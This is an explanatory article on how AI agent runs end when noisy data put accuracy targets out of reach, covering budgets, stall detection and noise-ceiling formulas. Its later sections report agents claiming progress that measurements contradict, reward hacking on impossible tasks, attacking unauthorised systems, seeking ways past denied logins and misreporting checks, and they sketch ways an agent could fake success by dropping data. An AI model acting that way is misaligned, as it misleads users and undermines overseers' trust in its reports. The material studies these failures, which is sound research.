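# Stopping rules and tool-call budgets for AI agents whose accuracy target noisy data may put out of reach

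## How an agent's run ends, and a case where the target could not be met

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after it receives the result of the last one. People give agents long technical jobs, such as finding an equation that fits a set of measurements or building a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. They often set a numerical target, telling the agent to continue until the equation's average error falls below 0.1%, for example, or until the classifier gets 95% of cases right.

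The success threshold both defines a good result and serves as the agent's signal to stop. If the data cannot support the threshold, that signal never comes. Real measurements contain noise, random error that no model can predict, and this limits the score of even a perfect model. If measurements have 1% noise, for example, the true equation misses them by about 0.8% on average, so an agent told to get below 0.1% can find the exact law and still not be finished. Similarly, if two categories overlap so much that the best possible classifier gets about 92.3% of cases right, an agent cannot honestly reach 95%, however long it works. Whoever sets up a run like this has to give the agent another stopping condition.

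### The loop and the ways out of it

The model itself only reads and writes text. The ordinary software around it, the harness, runs the programs. In Anthropic's *agent loop*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with its instructions and a description of the tools it may use.
2. The model replies with text, with a request to use a tool, or with both. A tool might run a program, search a folder or fit an equation; one such action is a tool call.
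3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads before each reply.
4. The model reads the longer context and decides again.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the harness takes that reply as the final answer. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked to fix failing software tests. It runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one and runs the tests again. Once every test passes, it writes a short closing message.

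An agent's run ends when the model stops calling tools. Nothing in the loop checks whether the task is done or even possible. Anthropic notes that without limits the loop continues until the model finishes on its own, which is fine for well-scoped tasks but can take a long time on open-ended ones. A task with an unreachable accuracy target is open-ended, even though a single number makes it look well-scoped, and the user may not know that the target is out of reach.

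A stopping rule is any condition that ends a run. People usually plan for a run to end in success, when the result meets the threshold. Either the agent reads the score in its context and stops, or the harness computes the score and ends the run.

A run can also end because it has used up its budget. The harness counts turns of the loop, tool calls or money spent, and stops the run at a maximum. A maximum on tool calls is called a tool-call budget. Anthropic's software accepts limits on turns and dollars, and a run that hits either one returns an error code so that the user's program can distinguish it from a success. A budget doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and it stops a failing run whatever the cause. But it doesn't show the cause, because a run that needed one more call ends the same way as one that could never have succeeded.

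Some harnesses instead check for lack of progress, such as a repeated action or a score that has stopped changing. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that automates the analysis of a type of DNA sequencing data. Its language model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have declared the task complete, so the harness detects the repetition and makes the model write its summary. The harness intervened 14 times over six sessions and broke the loop in 12 cases. The other two loops continued until they reached the call limit, which is a reasonable argument for keeping a budget as a backup to any subtler rule.

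Finally, the agent can judge the goal impossible and hand in what it has. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) allows this in an agent that searches for equations with an error below 0.1%. The prompt lets the agent submit its equation once it is sure that the error is low enough, or when many tries have convinced it that the target is out of reach. This is the only ending from which the user can learn something about the target, but also the only one that depends wholly on the model's judgement, and a model can give up on a reachable goal. To guard against that, the harness restarts the agent with the best equations so far, for up to 40 rounds of at most 25 turns each, so a verdict of "impossible" ends only the current round.

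Some agents have no reliable way to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports an automated scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects, in which manual review confirmed 68 endless-loop faults across 47 projects, under 1% of those scanned. In one of them, the program keeps prompting the model for a plan until the reply has the right format, with no limit on the number of attempts. The count covers only loops without a verified limit, so it would not include a project that has a sound limit but a target it cannot meet.

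Whether a run has succeeded also depends on which data the score comes from. The agent scores its attempts on the validation set while it works. The held-out set, which the agent cannot access, serves only to confirm the result at the end. For example, in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 samples per benchmark equation, using 250 to fit candidate formulas and 250 to guide the search. They kept all samples outside those 500 for the final measurement.

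### KeplerAgent and the 0.1% rule

The clearest published account of an unreachable target is *Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, San Diego. It presents KeplerAgent, an agent for symbolic regression, the search for an explicit formula that describes a set of data. The agent can run its own Python code to explore the data, have a second model interpret plots, and call a program that looks for symmetries. It uses what it learns to configure two established equation finders rather than writing formulas directly from the data. PySINDy picks a few terms from a library of candidates, and PySR evolves formulas by mutation and selection. After every call, the harness logs the outcome, and the agent reads the log before choosing its next step.

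The success threshold is a mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, below 0.1%. For n data points with measured values yᵢ and predictions f(xᵢ),

MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| / |yᵢ|.

Yang and colleagues print the whole prompt in an appendix. Once a result has a MAPE below 0.1%, the agent "MUST stop and return the final result", and this is labelled in capitals as the primary success condition. In a closing note, the prompt gives the same figure as the agent's primary goal and requires every equation in a multi-equation system to fit accurately. The researchers took the criterion from an earlier system, LLM-SR, and did not derive it from the noise in their own data.

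They did see the problem. On noisy real-world data, they write, even the true equation may have an error above the threshold, and a hard rule then wastes computing effort because the agent "will keep pursuing an impossible objective". Their remedy is a maximum number of tool calls. (They also describe the rule as applying to error on the test data, which weakens any success it reports.)

The prompt gives the agent no other way to end its run. The agent can reply with one tool call, a batch of up to three, or a final result "when no more tool calls are needed". The only condition the prompt gives for needing no more calls is a MAPE below 0.1%. It has no instruction for when the agent cannot meet the target, and it does not mention the limit on calls. It does forbid repeating a call with exactly the same parameters. This is a sensible rule against wasted work, but the easiest way for an agent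 that has run out of ideas to comply is to change a setting and call the same tool again.

One run in the appendix went much like that. The data came from a reaction-diffusion system, a pair of equations for two quantities u and v that react with each other while spreading through space. The first true equation is

u_t = u − u³ − uv² + u²v + v³ + 0.1(u_xx + u_yy),

where the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space. The agent began with PySINDy on its default settings and got a MAPE of 70%. It then called the symmetry finder, saw that the numerical answer was close to an exact rotation, and ran PySINDy again with that rotation as a constraint. This third step was good work. It returned equations with every correct term and no spurious ones; most coefficients were within 2% of the truth, and the two for diffusion were about 6% low.

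The MAPE was 15.584%, more than 150 times the threshold, so the agent continued. In the fourth step it allowed more complicated terms but got the same equations and the same error. It kept calling PySINDy with other settings, none of which helped, until it reached the maximum of ten iterations. It then returned the equations from step four.

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining error to noise, which the agent did not know about because it had skipped the exploratory analysis. They do not report the error of the true equation on the same data, so readers cannot tell how much of the 15.584% comes from noise and how much from the slightly wrong coefficients. They acknowledge the repetition and say the agent should have learned from the unchanged result that more complicated terms did not help. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models may well notice this sooner,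 but under the same instructions they would have no more permission to stop.

The size of the limit also appears only in the appendix, where the account of this run gives it as ten iterations. The main text mentions a maximum number of tool calls but gives no figure. Since one reply can include three calls, ten iterations could mean anywhere from ten to thirty calls. The paper reports no run without a limit.

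### What the noise cost

KeplerAgent's main test on noisy data used ten systems of two differential equations each, so there were 20 equations to find. The researchers added random error to every variable, with a standard deviation equal to 1% of that variable's own. They used 0.01% for the reaction-diffusion system, where more noise made the problem hard for every method they tried. They then used the noisy values to estimate the rates of change that the equations have to predict.

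That last step magnifies the noise. The usual estimate of the rate subtracts the reading before a given moment from the reading after it and divides by the time between them. In the system called "growth", the readings are 0.02 time units apart, so the divisor is 0.04. The difference of two readings, each with independent noise of size σ, has noise of √2 × σ, and dividing by 0.04 turns this into about 35σ. One of the equations in that system is ẏ = y, so the rate varies exactly as much as y does, and noise of 1% in y becomes noise of about 35% in the quantity to predict. No formula, including the true one, can predict that quantity with an average error of 0.1%.

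The table gives the averages that Yang and colleagues report for KeplerAgent and two comparison methods, LLM-SR and PySR on its own. An equation counts as recovered if it has the same form as the true one, allowing for small differences in the coefficients. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it.

| Method | Recovered: clean | Recovered: noisy | Runtime: clean | Runtime: noisy | Tokens: clean | Tokens: noisy |
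|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeplerAgent | 75% | 45% | 120 s | 147 s | 23,000 | 30,000 |
| LLM-SR | 30% | 10% | 3,648 s | 4,048 s | 182,000 | 184,000 |
| PySR alone | 40% | 15% | 119 s | 120 s | – | – |

KeplerAgent recovered 15 equations without noise and nine with it. With noise, it also took more than a fifth longer and used 30% more tokens. Noise put the accuracy target out of reach, but it also made the equations harder to find, so we can't tell how much of the extra 27 seconds and 7,000 tokens was due to the unreachable target.

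Harder problems take longer even when the agent has no fixed numerical target. The equation-finding agent in *LegoSR* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) submits its answer when it judges the evidence sufficient. On 25 problems with partial differential equations (equations involving change in both space and time), its median run took 5.3 minutes on clean data, 8.9 minutes with 1% noise and 12.1 minutes with 5%. KeplerAgent would presumably have taken some of its extra time under any stopping rule.

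The clean runs are also an imperfect baseline, because a quarter of their equations went unrecovered and some of those runs may also have reached the limit. The averages do not show how many runs of either kind did. Every figure in the table comes from runs with the limit in place, so a run that could not meet the threshold still stopped after ten iterations. The 30% includes whatever the threshold wasted within those ten, but how much it would have wasted without the limit is unknown. Isolating the effect would require running the agent on the same noisy data with two thresholds, one reachable and one not.

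Xia and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, although their benchmark data had no added noise in this test. They kept the agent and the problems the same and changed only the initial error goal. Looser goals than the usual 0.1% made almost no difference, since their system tightens the goal once the agent meets it. A goal ten times stricter than usual cut the share of problems solved to within 1% from 63.57% to 51.74%, and they report that the model became trapped during its search. The strict goal was too hard for the agent rather than ruled out by noise in the data, but the result still suggests that an excessive target can make answers worse as well as more expensive.

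### The same problem with other settings

LLM-PySR, the system that Xie and colleagues published in July 2026, also pairs a target with a limit, but it gives the language model much less to decide. The model proposes which variables and mathematical operations to search over. PySR finds and fits the formulas, and fixed numerical rules determine which formulas count as progress. The settings list two early-stopping targets, a score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.99. The search must complete at least two iterations before it can stop early, and it runs for at most ten.

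A target of 0.99 is far more forgiving than an error of 0.1%, because accuracy here means the share of predictions that fall within 10% of the true value. Measurement noise of 1% will hardly ever push a correct formula outside that band, so the true equation would pass, but so would some wrong ones. On 74 equations from physics, the average accuracy on the held-out data was 0.958, so at least some equations fell short of 0.99, and for those the search presumably ended at the tenth iteration. LLM-PySR then returns its best formula. Like KeplerAgent, it has no separate ending for a target that the data rule out, though with a tolerance this wide it will need one less often.

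Mao and colleagues dropped the fixed score. Their harness estimates the noise before the search begins and gives the estimate to the agent. It allows a generous 400 steps per run, with a soft limit of 60 minutes and a hard limit of 120. In one of their examples, a wave equation with 1% noise in the data, the agent found a formula with the right terms, but its predictions were 28.9% off. Because this error was far above the noise level, the agent traced it to badly estimated derivatives and changed its method. It then submitted an equation that was 1.8% off. The true equation is 1.6% off on the same data, so under a rule requiring 0.1% on this measure, the agent would have had to keep working after finding either equation.

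## What agents do when the target is out of reach

An agent that cannot reach its target, and has no other instruction for when to stop, may repeat an attempt with trivial changes or keep trying new approaches that don't improve accuracy. It may also falsely report that it has made progress or met the target. Fruitless attempts waste money, and false reports also mislead whoever uses the result. These failures can occur in the same run, but each leaves different evidence in the log.

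| What the agent does | What appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Repeats itself | Calls to the same tool with barely different settings and almost identical scores |
| Tries new things that gain nothing | Calls that really differ, while the best score stays flat or moves by less than the noise in the score |
| Reports progress that did not happen | Summaries describing improvements, next to measured scores that stayed level or got worse |
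| Claims success falsely | A final message announcing success, with no score that meets the target, or with one that the agent got by changing the test, the data or the metric |

A reviewer can catch an agent's false reports only if the harness records the scores itself, because the agent's summary will match its claims.

### Attempts that gain nothing

Like KeplerAgent with its calls to PySINDy, agents in much larger projects make fruitless attempts. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe agents that ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. In each experiment, an agent changed a training program or its settings, trained a model and kept the change if the score improved.

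One of the two systems sorts books into nested clusters. Its main score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books within a cluster are. The agent raised this score from 0.348 to 0.735 over the whole campaign, but it also spent long stretches without improving it. In one run it made five attempts in a row to improve an earlier design, and the scores stayed within ±0.008. In another it tried four values of a single setting and got results within 0.01 of each other.

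The agent also repeated known failures. Training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model overfit, and the agent's instructions recorded this and forbade another test. The agent still tested it at least six times over several runs, reasoning each time that "this time the context is different". Chandran and colleagues blame the agent's limited context, lack of lasting memory and tendency to rationalize.

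This system also had targets that it could not meet. The agent found that it could raise coherence by making more and smaller clusters, until those at the deeper levels held only one book each. The researchers then added criteria for how well the clusters matched genres and for their median size. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three criteria at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict whatever the settings. They call the agent's behaviour metric fixation, because it optimized the metric without checking whether the metric was right or the targets were feasible. They infer the conflict from the failures, which is weaker evidence than a calculation of what the data allow. The conclusion was still useful, because the team then dealt with the trade-off in a separate step outside the model.

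A flat score doesn't prove that a target is impossible, though. Amazon's other system suggests six books to a customer, and its score is how often these include the customer's next purchase. After several experiments with diminishing returns, the score was stuck at 5.48%. The harness then called a second model, which it used only when progress stalled, and this model attributed the problem to the input data. The agent rebuilt the input, and the score rose to 5.98% within three experiments and eventually to 6.90%.

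An agent therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether its approach is exhausted or the target is impossible. In the equation example, the noise level helps it interpret them. An error stuck at 0.8% is about what the true equation would get with 1% noise, whereas an error stuck at 5% leaves room for a better equation.

Sometimes the program around the model causes the repetition, as in the endless loops that *When Agents Do Not Stop* reports. The popular agent frameworks all offer some kind of cap, and the loops arise because developers leave it out, set it badly or attach it to something other than the step that repeats. In a project called Bisheng, for example, one loop calls the model again whenever its reply includes a request for a web search. The code contains a break command, but it ends only an inner loop, so the outer loop continues until a reply contains no search request.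 Each pass also adds to the context, which makes the next call more expensive.

### Reported progress and measured progress

An agent that cannot see a measured score may believe it is making progress when its results are getting worse. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator on a separate network, which the agent could not reach, calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up on each version of the site.

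In one run the site started with 33 sign-ups. Sign-ups rose to 47 after the agent removed two unnecessary steps, to 95 after it rewrote the landing page, and to 104 after it dropped a verification step. The agent then added social proof, an email field and a customer testimonial, all standard advice for such pages, and sign-ups fell to 98, then 97, then 91. The loop accepted all six changes because the agent claimed each was an improvement.

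Across the whole experiment the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 of its cycles, and in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs of six cycles for each:

| Who decides | Harmful or useless changes accepted | Real improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
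| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The zeros in the bottom row follow from the rule, which accepts a change only if the measured number rises. The stronger model's prompt told it to demand evidence and reject by default, but it still made errors in both directions because nothing it could read showed how visitors would respond. It made no errors on a second task, where the requirements were visible in the files, such as a text of 40 to 80 words. When the agent judged its own changes, half of those it accepted still achieved nothing.

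This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the error rates depend on how Park and Choi set up the simulated visitors. They also describe a real web service whose agent ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. It noticed the stagnation, but its rule for success counted new analysis, including analysis of the stagnation. Park and Choi offer this as motivation rather than proof, since it is a single uncontrolled case.

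An agent that fits equations is in a better position because it gets an error value after every attempt. It can still describe a change within the noise as an improvement, and a harness that keeps only the latest version can still lose the best one. A safer harness saves the version with the best measured score, regardless of the agent's opinion.

### False success on impossible tasks

Developers have begun to test what their models do when a task has no honest solution. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. They usually count instances of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. When a hack succeeds on an impossible task, it looks to the user as if the model completed the task.

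*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates of hacking on tasks the models could not properly complete. Claude Opus 4.6 is an earlier model.

| Impossible tasks | Model | No warning against hacking | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
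| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

A warning reduced hacking in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 hacked the computer tasks more often with the warning than without it. The lowest hack rate for coding was one attempt in five. The same summary also lists agents that retried a failed action hundreds of times or invented input data.

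Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, in which the agent has to break into a target and retrieve a secret code. The testers put a second copy of the code on a system the agent was not authorized to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, though it solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of cases. When it launched Astra, OpenAI also announced figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

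A less dramatic test was closer to an ordinary run. OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search, but no working search tool, and checked whether they admitted in the final message that they had been unable to search. Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not made. In a third test, the models met a barrier they were supposed to respect, such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra, the newer model, still did so in 19%.

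False reports are much rarer over a broad mix of tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an automated check for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The check flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same training environments. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. For a run with an impossible target, the tests on impossible tasks, where hacking rates were often above 10%, are a better guide than these overall rates.

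None of these tests used a target that noise had put out of reach. An agent fitting an equation could get a similar false success by discarding the noisiest measurements, or by smoothing the data and testing its predictions against the smoothed values. An agent building a classifier could drop the ambiguous cases from the validation set and report 95% accuracy on the rest. The logged score would be correct for the data used, so a reviewer would also have to check which data that was.

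### Agents that recognize failure and carry on

Agents that fail in these ways may not notice that they are failing, or they may notice and continue anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases in an experiment with a search tool. Seven agents received questions that require two facts, along with ten paragraphs that contained both. Each agent could search the paragraphs, look up a word or submit an answer, and it had eight actions per question.

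The researchers then made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, broke down partway or worked normally. An agent would therefore do badly if it always quit at once or never quit.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether that result had been "useful" or "useless". The original run continued without any trace of the question, so recording the agent's judgement could not affect its next action.

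Every model with recorded judgements correctly called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But even after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents submitted an answer on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so on one question out of 292.

Most of the agents searched until the budget ran out, although they would have done better to stop. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answer after the fifth useless result, the model was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without this rule, it used up its budget on 282 of the same questions. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the study, was the only one whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness would have stopped it.

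### Stating a rule and enforcing it

Zhang and colleagues next tried to get the agents to stop. In one prompt, they told the agents to stop searching and answer from memory after five useless results in a row. In another, they stated the budget of eight actions, included a countdown, and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. In a third setup, the harness enforced the stopping rule by removing the search tools after five results in a row were judged useless, so the agent could only answer.

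The success rate doesn't show why an agent stopped, since one that always waits for the deadline can score as well as one that reacts to bad results. The researchers therefore compared agents at the same step of a run:

Δ is the probability that an agent answers now if it judged every result so far useless, minus the probability that it answers now if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

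Δ is zero for an agent that stops at a set time regardless of its results, positive for one that stops because useless results have piled up, and negative for one that stops more readily when it has already found something useful. The table gives the four open models' success rates over all six patterns of tool failure, with Δ in brackets. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

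| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Rule stated | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
| Budget stated | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Rule enforced | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
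| Budget stated and rule enforced | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Stating the rule had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B sometimes followed it, and the other two models answered early regardless of what they had judged.

Stating the budget raised success for every model, but it led the three smaller models to answer at the deadline rather than when the evidence ran out. With a failing tool, 51–79% of their answers came on the last action. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, they typically answered on the sixteenth, making about twice as many tool calls but being right no more often. The larger Qwen3-32B answered earlier, at around the sixth action, but doubling the budget still led it to make 46% more calls for no gain.

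The enforced rule has a positive Δ by design, so its effect on success and cost is better evidence for it. It raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the budget was doubled, most of the models tested still answered at the same action as before. Qwen2.5-7B often answered after a single useless result, long before the rule could apply. Combining the rule with a stated budget worked at least about as well as either measure alone, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B.

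Other kinds of information didn't make the models stop according to the evidence either. Zhang and colleagues showed the three smaller models a running count of their own useless judgements, but the models still didn't use it to decide when to stop. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory, it quit too soon. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Stating a price for each call led Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer almost every question regardless of the evidence. This gave it a higher success rate than the enforced rule did, so a prompt can be enough for someone who cares only about the score.

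Some differences between fitting a model to data and searching for facts make stopping easier in a fitting run. The harness already has a score for every attempt, so it can detect a lack of progress without relying on the agent's judgment. The agent also loses less by stopping, because it can submit the best equation it has found even if it misses a 0.1% error target, whereas an agent that gives up a search has to guess from memory.

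However, failure may be harder to recognize in an equation with an error of 0.8%, which can look almost right, than in a paragraph about the wrong subject, which is obviously useless. When Zhang and colleagues used failed results that were on the right topic, the agents called them useless less often, between 76% and 97% of the time. After judging five of these results useless, the agents still gave an answer on no more than 23% of questions.

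The limit of five doesn't transfer either. The researchers chose it for tools that recovered after at most three failures. With tools that recovered only after five failures, enforcing the limit cut Qwen3-8B's success by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14, because it stopped the models just before the tool began to work. An agent fitting equations may need many poor attempts before a good one, so whoever sets such a limit has to tune it on similar problems.

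### Why agents carry on

One explanation is that training rewards models for completing tasks. Anthropic found direct evidence that training can have this effect. Some of its training tasks opened on a login screen without providing a password, and guessing a common one earned a reward. The behaviour spread to tasks where it had not been rewarded. In a test that also withheld the password, every Claude model in production tried to get credentials in every run. Anthropic judged that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged hacking or made it possible, and it removed them from future training. OpenAI likewise attributes much of the misbehaviour in its coding agents to their being too eager to finish the task.

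This explains cheating and workarounds better than it explains fruitless persistence. Zhang and colleagues tested one agent, Search-R1, whose developers had trained it to search by rewarding right answers. When its tool failed, the agent answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. A longer run of failures did not make it more likely to stop. Its training had not taught it when to give up, but the experiment can't show whether the training made it more persistent.

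Agents may also misjudge their chances. The researchers asked the agents, again in copies of the conversation, how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. But the agents often acted against their own estimates. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering. Such self-reports may not reflect what drives the models' choices, but they give little support to the idea that false optimism is the main cause. Wrong beliefs probably matter more in cases like Park and Choi's website, where the agent had no measurements to correct them.

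The remaining explanation, that agents judge correctly but still don't decide to stop, fits the search experiment best. The agents recognized the useless results, a reminder of the count made no difference, and success rose once the harness made the decision to stop for them. The evidence is strongest for small open models. Claude Sonnet 5 did part of what the rule does on its own, and on the 100 questions it attempted, the rule's overall benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models may therefore need the rule less. It is unclear whether more reasoning could replace the rule. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool, but it also quit early on many questions where the tool would have recovered.

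The agents in Zhang's experiment could answer at any time, but KeplerAgent's prompt did not allow that. KeplerAgent could therefore have persisted for any of these reasons or simply because it was following its instructions.

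## Finding the best score the data allow and setting the target by it

Whoever sets an agent's accuracy target can usually check beforehand whether the data allow it. The best attainable score is what a perfect model of the underlying relationship would get, on average, on the noisy data. For an equation, it depends on the noise in the measurements, and for a classifier, on how much the categories overlap and how many labels are wrong. The calculation is short, but measuring the noise takes more work and is more prone to error.

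### The limit for measurements

Suppose that each measurement equals the true value multiplied by (1 + sz), where s is the relative size of the noise and z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 1% noise, s is 0.01. The true equation predicts the true value, so its percentage error on a single point is very nearly s × |z|. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.798, which gives

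expected MAPE of the true equation ≈ s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s.

With 1% noise, the lowest error the data allow is 0.80%, eight times KeplerAgent's threshold of 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% requires noise below about 0.125%. Averaging repeated readings reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so getting from 1% to 0.125% would take 64 readings of every point.

The formula assumes that noise grows in proportion to the value. Many instruments instead have noise of a fixed size, which inflates MAPE near zero because MAPE divides each error by the measured value. With fixed noise of 0.01, a point whose true value is 1 adds an error of about 0.8%, but a point whose true value is 0.1 adds about 8%. If a tenth of the points have the smaller value, the true equation's MAPE nearly doubles, to 1.5%. If the quantity passes through zero, a few points can dominate the average. Rates of change pass through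 zero at every peak and trough, which may explain part of the 15.584% error that KeplerAgent could not reduce in its reaction-diffusion example.

R², the share of the variation in the measured values that a model explains, doesn't have this problem. Its limit is

R² = 1 − σ²/Var(y),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and Var(y) is the variance of the measured values, noise included. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the signal's, the true equation gets an R² of 0.9999. A target of 0.999 for R² is therefore easy to reach on data that put a MAPE of 0.1% far out of reach, although both might sound like "99.9% accurate".

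The best possible score falls sharply when the equation has to predict rates of change estimated from noisy readings. For example, with the 35% noise in KeplerAgent's "growth" system, even the true equation could explain only about 89% of the variation in the rates.

When there is no convenient formula for a score's limit, a short simulation will give it. The user takes a plausible equation, adds noise of the measured size to its predictions, scores the original predictions against the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The average score is the limit. *RECOVER* (2022), which describes a system for finding drug combinations that work better together, takes a similar approach. The researchers measured how much each combination's score varied between repeated experiments, then calculated how well a perfect regression model would do with that much noise. Noise alone limited performance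 significantly, and their own model's modest-looking results were reasonably close to that limit.

### The limit for a classifier

Suppose that 70% of the cases that look exactly alike to a classifier belong to category A and 30% to category B. The best it can do is to answer A every time, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error, b, is this unavoidable error averaged over all cases. With two categories,

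b = average of min(p, 1 − p),

where p is the probability that a case belongs to category A, given everything the classifier can see.

Wrong labels add to the measured error. Suppose that each label is flipped with probability f, independently of the case, and that f is below one half. The best classifier then loses a point when it is right and the label is wrong, which happens in (1 − b)f of cases, and when it is wrong and the label is right, which happens in b(1 − f). When both are wrong, they agree, and it gets a point it doesn't deserve. Its error against the noisy labels is therefore

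(1 − b)f + b(1 − f) = f + b(1 − 2f).

With a Bayes error of 3% and 5% of labels flipped, the lowest expected error measured against those labels is 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 7.7%. The best attainable accuracy is therefore 92.3%, so no honest method can be expected to reach 95%. The classifier that scores 92.3% is right in 97% of cases, but the wrong labels lower its score.

By the same formula, if b is 3%, a perfect classifier can reach the 95% target only if fewer than about 2.1% of the labels are wrong. Correcting every label would raise the limit only to 97%. Only the labels in the validation set affect this limit, because the score is computed from them. Wrong labels in the training data just make a good classifier harder to find.

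*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) gives more general versions of this result. One covers any number of categories, and another allows some categories to be mislabelled more often than others, as long as the errors don't change which category is most likely for each case. Neither covers annotators who make more mistakes on hard cases, as people generally do. The simple formula somewhat underestimates the best possible score for such annotators, because a wrong label lowers that score less when the top categories were almost equally likely anyway.

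### Measuring the noise in measurements

The most direct way to estimate σ² is to measure the same thing twice. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true value and leaves the difference between two independent errors, which has variance 2σ². Half the average squared difference over many pairs therefore estimates σ². When the noise is proportional to the measured value, each difference should be expressed as a percentage of its pair's mean.

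Estimating σ precisely takes many pairs. With m pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(2m) of its value, which is 10% for 50 pairs and 2% for 1,250. If 50 pairs give an estimate of 1% noise, the true noise could easily be 0.9% or 1.1%, so the true equation's MAPE could be anywhere from 0.72% to 0.88%.

Repeated measurements also don't reveal noise that they share. *Lo-Hi* (2023), a benchmark for machine learning in drug discovery, cites figures for a standard measure of how strongly a compound inhibits a protein. Results for the same compound and protein have a standard deviation of about 0.20 within one laboratory but 0.68 in ChEMBL, a database that pools results from many. If the values in a dataset had a standard deviation of 1, the highest achievable R² would be 0.96 with the smaller figure and 0.54 with the larger. When an agent works on pooled data, the repeats used to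 estimate this limit therefore need to come from different laboratories too.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they test how well a model predicts brain activity. They call the limit a noise ceiling and estimate it from repeated recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for the behaviour of four common estimators and checked them by simulation. They found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling, each in different settings. A target based on an underestimate would be too easy, and a model that seemed to have reached the limit might still have room to improve.

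One precaution is to report the best achievable score as a range. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes a method that compares each person's data with the group average twice, first with that person included in the average and then with them left out. The first comparison overestimates the best achievable score and the second underestimates it, so the true value lies between them.

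### Estimating a classifier's limit from its labels

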